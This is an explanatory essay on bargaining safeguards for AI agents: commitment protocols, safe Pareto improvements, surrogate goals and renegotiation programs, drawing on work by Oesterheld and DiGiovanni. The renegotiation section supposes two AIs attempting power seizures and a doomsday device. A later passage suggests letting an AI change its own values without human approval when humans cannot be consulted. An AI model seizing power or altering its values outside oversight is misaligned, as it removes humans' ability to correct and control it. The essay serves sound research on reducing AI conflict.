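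### A compulsory delay

Under a protocol called Boomerang, no commitment binds immediately. The name comes from a version of Chicken in which a driver throws her steering wheel out of the window, but it flies back and she has one chance to catch it. The protocol needs a shared system for making commitments, which could be the Ethereum blockchain or a powerful international body, and it has four rules.

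1. Every commitment stays tentative for a fixed period after its author publishes it. The system records the time of publication, and nobody can shorten the period.
2. Before the period ends, the author submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw the commitment, and opens it afterwards. The seal is a string of characters that doesn't give the decision away but lets anyone check it later.
3. A decision may depend on the decision about another commitment only if that other commitment's period ends earlier.
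4. An agent may allow an earlier commitment to depend on its own later one, and the earlier agent is free to refuse.

The protocol's designer works through a harsher game of Chicken, in which a crash gives each driver −100, a driver who dares alone gets 10 and one who swerves gets −20. The tentative period lasts one minute, and the cars would meet after three minutes.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
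| 0:01 | Alice publishes a commitment to dare. |
| 0:02 | Bob, who hasn't seen hers in time, does the same. |
| 0:53 | Bob seals his decision: he will withdraw unless Alice withdraws. |
| 0:55 | Alice seals hers: she will not withdraw. |
| 1:01 and 1:02 | The two tentative periods end. |
| 1:04 to 1:07 | Both open their decisions. Alice's commitment binds, Bob's lapses, and he swerves. |

Sealing that decision is a good choice for Bob. If Alice withdraws, his commitment stands and he gets 10, as he would by daring unconditionally. If she doesn't, he gets −20 instead of −100. Daring unconditionally could help him only if Alice learned of it before 1:01 and was frightened into withdrawing, which the seal is meant to prevent. As a further precaution, anyone who learns a decision early gains the power to cancel the commitment, so Bob can't safely show his decision to Alice.

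The fourth rule lets the drivers improve on a hasty result. At 0:37, Bob could offer to stop, publicly declare Alice the braver driver and pay her one point if she stops too. That would give her 11 instead of 10 and him −1 instead of −20. Alice can withdraw on the condition that he keeps this promise, which the third rule alone would forbid.

The designer wants to confine the race to the very beginning, and several rules exist only because simpler versions would create new races. If agents could end the tentative period early, they would race to do so. Sealing a decision immediately after publishing it suggests that the author doesn't intend to withdraw, so the protocol may have to forbid early sealing. Under the fourth rule, Alice could keep rejecting Bob's offers until time ran out in order to get a better one, so offers may need a separate deadline. Agents could also get around the secrecy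 by announcing a decision publicly and paying a reliable third party to seal and submit it.

A driver who wanted a reputation for ruthlessness might dare even when second. Anonymity would prevent this, but would also remove the benefits of a good reputation. The designer considers adoption the hardest part, because the rules are useless if agents can bind themselves more easily elsewhere. Adoption may be easier early on, before agents know whom the protocol will favour. Even universal adoption would settle only who committed first by the clock. If Alice can predict before the start that Bob will never withdraw, sealing his decision does not hide it from her, and he is first in logical time even if the system records him as second.

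### Making a clash less destructive

If Alice and Bob can't prevent every clash, they might agree to make clashes less harmful, but doing this carelessly leaves both worse off. In ordinary Chicken, two drivers who can't see each other dare one time in ten and expect −0.1 each. If padding on the cars reduced the loss in a crash from 10 to 2, daring would be worthwhile whenever the other driver was less than 50 percent likely to dare. Each would then dare half the time, they would crash a quarter of the time, and each would expect −0.5.

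A safe Pareto improvement avoids this by changing what happens in a clash without otherwise changing how the parties bargain. The change leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the term for games that people play through representatives. The players jointly restrict the options and change the goals of their representatives, instead of telling them to do their best in the original game.

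Two countries on the brink of war could agree to a lottery instead. In the earlier fight over 100 points, which Alice would win three times out of four, fighting was worth 45 to her and 15 to Bob. A lottery with the same odds destroys nothing, so it is worth 75 to Alice and 25 to Bob. But if Alice demands 80, Bob would accept the remaining 20 to avoid a fight worth 15 to him, but not to avoid a lottery worth 25. Alice would then get 75 instead of 80, which gives her a reason to refuse the lottery. Agreeing to it is safe for her only if Bob commits to accepting whatever he would have accepted if the alternative were war.

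This can work even if Alice and Bob have incompatible ideas of a just division, because both can still prefer the lottery to the war. The Center on Long-Term Risk has a research programme on such improvements. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026) sets out the Center's plans and the questions it considers open.

### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is a goal an agent adopts so that others will threaten that goal instead of what the agent originally cared about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it a year later.

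Suppose Bob threatens to burn down Alice's warehouse unless her AI gives him 20 points. Alice would lose 100 points from the fire and Bob would lose 10, and the AI gives in to such threats 70 percent of the time. Alice changes the AI so that it also has the goal of preventing a certain crate of waste paper from being burned, and responds to threats against the crate exactly as it does to threats against the warehouse. Bob would lose 9 points by burning the crate.

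| Bob threatens | Bob's average | Alice's average |
|---|---|---|
| The warehouse | 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11 | −0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 100 = −44 |
| The crate | 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 9 = 11.3 | −0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 0 = −14 |

Bob prefers to threaten the crate, and Alice is 30 points better off when he does. He has almost no reason to change his demand, because the AI is as likely to pay as before.

The AI doesn't need a new goal for this. DiGiovanni describes a more general property, concession equivalence, which means that for any demand, the AI is as likely to give in to a threat against the substitute as to an equally credible threat against the real thing. Bob has to believe the AI has this property. If he suspects it would pay only 68 percent of the time to save the crate, threatening the crate is worth 10.72 to him, and he threatens the warehouse instead. Alice can make up for his doubt by choosing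 a substitute that is cheaper for him to destroy. If destroying the crate costs him 7, threatening it is worth 11.36 to him even at 68 percent.

### Renegotiation programs

An agent can also write the softer outcome into its commitment. A renegotiation program first checks whether the other side is running one too. If not, it follows its original strategy. If so, it makes the same demand it would otherwise have made. It proposes a less harmful outcome only if the demands clash, and that outcome takes effect only if the other program proposes the same one. Otherwise both programs keep their conflicting demands.

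In DiGiovanni's example, two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor that will replace them both, and each will try to seize power if the talks fail. One submits a program that demands a 50 percent share no matter what. The other simultaneously submits a program that demands 80 percent and sets off a doomsday device if refused. The demands total 130 percent, so the device goes off.

With renegotiation programs, the AIs still demand 50 and 80 percent, and still clash. Both programs then propose that each AI attempt its takeover without any doomsday device. Because the proposals match, the AIs carry them out. The resulting power struggle is ugly, but both prefer it to the device. Neither AI lowers its demand, and each would have acted as originally planned if the other had not renegotiated.

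The programs have to propose the same thing, so the dispute could restart over what to propose. One AI might propose that both disarm, while the other proposes that only its opponent does. Oesterheld and Conitzer had already noted this difficulty, known as the selection problem.

### What agents can secure without agreeing on terms

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives a partial solution. In its example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first assistant's employer and 1 to the second's, slot 2 is worth the reverse, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, nobody meets and both employers get 0.

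The assistants can fail to agree even though they can read each other's code. Each might use a program that insists on its own employer's best slot unless the other program always insists on its own, in which case it yields. Always insisting gets 3 against this yielding program, so it is the better choice for an assistant that thinks the other is more than 25 percent likely to be running it. If both think so, both always insist and the meeting never happens.

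To avoid the selection problem, each program announces a list of outcomes it would accept in place of the clash, and the list may depend on the other program. If the lists overlap, a selection rule given in advance picks an outcome from the overlap that can't be improved for one side without hurting the other. If the lists don't overlap, the clash remains the outcome.

Suppose the first assistant would list only slot 1. It can add slot 3 at no risk. If the other assistant also accepts slot 1, the rule picks slot 1, because it is better than slot 3 for one side and no worse for the other. If the other accepts only slots 2 and 3, they meet in slot 3 instead of not at all. The first assistant has less reason to list slot 2, since the rule might then pick it even when slot 1 was available. The other assistant reasons the same way, so both lists include slot 3.

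An agent that concedes everything gets its concession payoff, which is its payoff in the efficient outcome it likes least. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each agent expects to do at least as well by using a program that will accept outcomes guaranteeing both sides their concession payoffs. When both use such programs, neither ends up worse off than if it had conceded everything. The table applies this general guarantee to four games.

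| Game | Payoffs in a clash | Payoff to each from conceding everything | Guaranteed payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging a meeting | 0, 0 | 1 | 1, 1 |
| Chicken | −10, −10 | −1 | −1, −1 |
| Demand game | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| Fight over 100 points | 45, 15 | 0 | 45, 15 |

The guarantee thus removes the worst of a crash in Chicken but does nothing in the demand game, where a clash is no worse than surrender. It matters most when conflict could destroy both sides. In July 2024, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton explained in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* that if both sides would rather yield to any demand than face annihilation, the guarantee rules annihilation out. To give each driver −1 in Chicken, the programs might agree to both swerve nine times in ten and crash otherwise. Yudkowsky's stepwise retreat can secure the same minimum when everyone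 uses it, but he did not prove that each agent would want to use it.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The agents commit independently. Each either thinks that its choice says almost nothing about what the others will choose, or ignores what it says.
- Every commitment is perfectly credible, because the agents can read one another's programs and check how those programs would have responded to different ones.
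- Each agent knows what every outcome is worth to everyone and which strategies are possible.
- No agent expects others to bargain harder because it is willing to renegotiate, or because it has added these fallback outcomes to its list.
- An agent that expects to do equally well with or without renegotiation chooses to renegotiate, and likewise prefers the longer list.
- The agents use the same selection rule, and adding outcomes that everyone likes at least as much as the one it would have picked never makes its choice worse for anyone.
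- The range of possible outcomes is continuous, which lotteries can ensure.

The agents have no reason to disagree about which selection rule to use, since they can adjust their lists to get the same result from any rule. Independence is a much stronger assumption than agreement on a rule, because it sets aside the commitment race. An agent violates it by announcing its program early to influence others, or by holding back in Chicken because it expects others to reason as it does. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work in which the core of the argument did not seem to need simultaneous commitment, but considers this unconfirmed.

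The expectation that nobody will bargain harder is also doubtful. In Chicken, suppose Alice's program offers the −1 fallback to any Bob who runs a program of the same type. If Bob dares, he gets +1 when she swerves and −1 when she doesn't. If he swerves, he gets 0 or −1. Daring can no longer leave him worse off than swerving, so he always dares. DiGiovanni acknowledges this flaw in the published algorithm, which offers the fallback unconditionally. The likely fix is to offer it only to opponents who don't bargain harder against agents that offer one, so that Bob would lose the fallback if he tried to exploit it.

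### Two tests for inflated demands

Even with that repair, an agent may demand more from the start because it expects clashes to be mild, a problem insurers call moral hazard. Its counterpart will foresee this and may refuse to take part, so the agent needs some way to show that its demand isn't inflated. DiGiovanni describes two candidate tests.

Under participation independence, an agent demands what it would have demanded if its counterpart had not participated, so the counterpart is no worse off participating than refusing. In the 2024 paper's setting, this condition and the assumptions about beliefs are enough for each agent to want to participate.

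Foreknowledge independence is stricter. It requires the agent to make the same demand it would have made if it had known beforehand that its counterpart would not take part.

Alice can pass the first test but fail the second. Suppose she thinks Bob has an 85 percent chance of accepting a demand for 60 points and a 95 percent chance of accepting a demand for 50. She would lose 50 points in a real fight and 10 in a simulated one.

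| What Alice believes when she sets her demand | Average cost of a clash | Value of demanding 60 | Value of demanding 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob is 80 percent likely to take part | 18 | 48.3 | 46.6 |
| Bob will not take part | 50 | 43.5 | 45.0 |

She demands 60 and sticks to it whether or not Bob takes part, so she passes the first test. But if she had known that he would stay out, she would have demanded 50. So if Bob stays out, the safeguard raises the demand he faces and, by her own estimates, raises the chance of a real fight with him from 5 to 15 percent.

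DiGiovanni finds the argument for participation independence simpler and is less sure what exactly justifies the stricter test, though some researchers consider it important. An advantage of this test is that an agent that passes it can't provoke extra conflict with those who refuse to join. But the agent's designers may have to arrange its development much more deliberately.

### Promises that a court could check

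Both tests depend on what an agent would have done in circumstances that never arose. People can't prove this by showing one another their source code or by having a court inspect their intentions. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) look for safe Pareto improvements that rely only on commitments an observer can check afterwards from the parties' actions.

In one example, two countries dispute a sea passage opened by melting ice. Each can send its navy or merely announce a claim. They agree to settle the dispute with a token game instead. Each country writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, and they turn the papers over. The result determines which prearranged lottery selects their real actions.

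| What the two countries choose | Payoffs in the real dispute | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2 and 2 | 3.2 and 3.2 |
| One navy, one announcement | 5 and 0 | 5 and 2 |
| Both navies | −10 and −10 | −4 and −4 |

The extra value comes from actions neither country would take alone. If both claim the whole passage and only one sends its navy, that country gets 8 and the other −1, for a total of 7 instead of 5. But a country that claims the whole passage by itself provokes international outrage, so by default neither does. If a lottery decides which country sends its navy, and one country wins two thirds of the time, that country gets 5 on average and the other gets 2.

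Every payoff in the token game is 0.6 times the original plus 2. (A 2025 version of the paper lists −5.5 for two navies, but the stated formula gives −4.) The differences between payoffs all shrink in proportion, so the incentives stay the same. In both games, sending the navy has the higher expected payoff only if the probability that the other country announces is above 10/13, or about 77 percent. Padding the cars in Chicken did change the incentives, because it made a crash less bad and left the other payoffs the same.

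Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that people play two games with the same structure in the same way, and that options which are always worse than another don't affect how they play. They also study agreements to give up certain actions, and agreements that depend on what each side credibly reveals it would have done. A computer can quickly determine whether an improvement exists for token games with lotteries, but doing so for agreements to give up actions is computationally very hard in general.

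A token game doesn't end the race to commit. A country that is known to have settled on "navy" first still gets 5, while the other gets 2, so being first is worth 3 points instead of 5. The countries also have to choose among many possible token games. And an improvement on the default way of playing isn't necessarily better than every other strategy, so agents might reject both the default and its improved version in favour of something else. DiGiovanni credits Oesterheld with pointing out this gap. The 2024 paper tries to close it by allowing any original strategy.

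### When to adopt the safeguard

The order of commitments also matters for surrogate goals. Oesterheld advises agents to "first adopt surrogate goals and only then decide" on other commitments. If Alice's AI already hates the idea of the crate of waste paper burning when it decides how to respond to threats, it will sometimes pay. If Alice decides first, expecting Bob to threaten only the crate, she will tell the AI never to pay. Bob can see that threatening the crate is then useless, so he threatens the warehouse instead.

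Merely planning to adopt a surrogate goal can cause the same trouble. Oesterheld gives the example of someone who will hand over their resources to an AI in 20 years. If they make many decisions differently in the meantime because they expect surrogate goals to protect them, others have reason to object. The stricter test for inflated demands would forbid this, so early adoption matters more under that test.

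Hasty commitments can also rule out the safeguards, and DiGiovanni separates two ways this might happen. First, an agent may lose the ability to carry out a safe Pareto improvement. An AI loses it by binding itself to set off its doomsday device whenever anyone refuses its demand, whatever program they run. Second, an agent may destroy other agents' incentive to join a safe Pareto improvement. Waiting too long might be enough to do this, if agents turn out to have less reason to join once someone else has moved first.

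The fear of learning too much could undermine those incentives as well. An agent that doesn't want to be exploited may avoid reading its opponent's program closely and look only at crude features, such as whether the opponent uses safe Pareto improvements. It might then bargain harder against every opponent that uses them. An offer conditional on good behaviour can't discourage this, because the agent never reads the condition.

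Developers could accidentally prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. In DiGiovanni's example, they forbid it to change its values without human approval, which sounds prudent. A war between AIs then threatens or kills the people who could approve the change, so the AI can't adopt the goal. The developers could have made an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult humans.

Otherwise, the agenda mainly recommends that AI companies take easy steps to keep the option open, such as including good material on the subject in training data. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer ones, and to compile a checklist of ways the option could be lost. DiGiovanni warns that such efforts might backfire by delaying commitments that would support safe Pareto improvements, and that conflict may break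 out before anyone has adopted them.

DiGiovanni thinks it is likely, but not overwhelmingly likely, that powerful AIs will use safe Pareto improvements even without these efforts. The models available in April 2026 were mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given substantial background. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post would leave the choice of bargaining strategy mostly to smarter AIs, while making sure safeguards of this kind are in place before it is too late.
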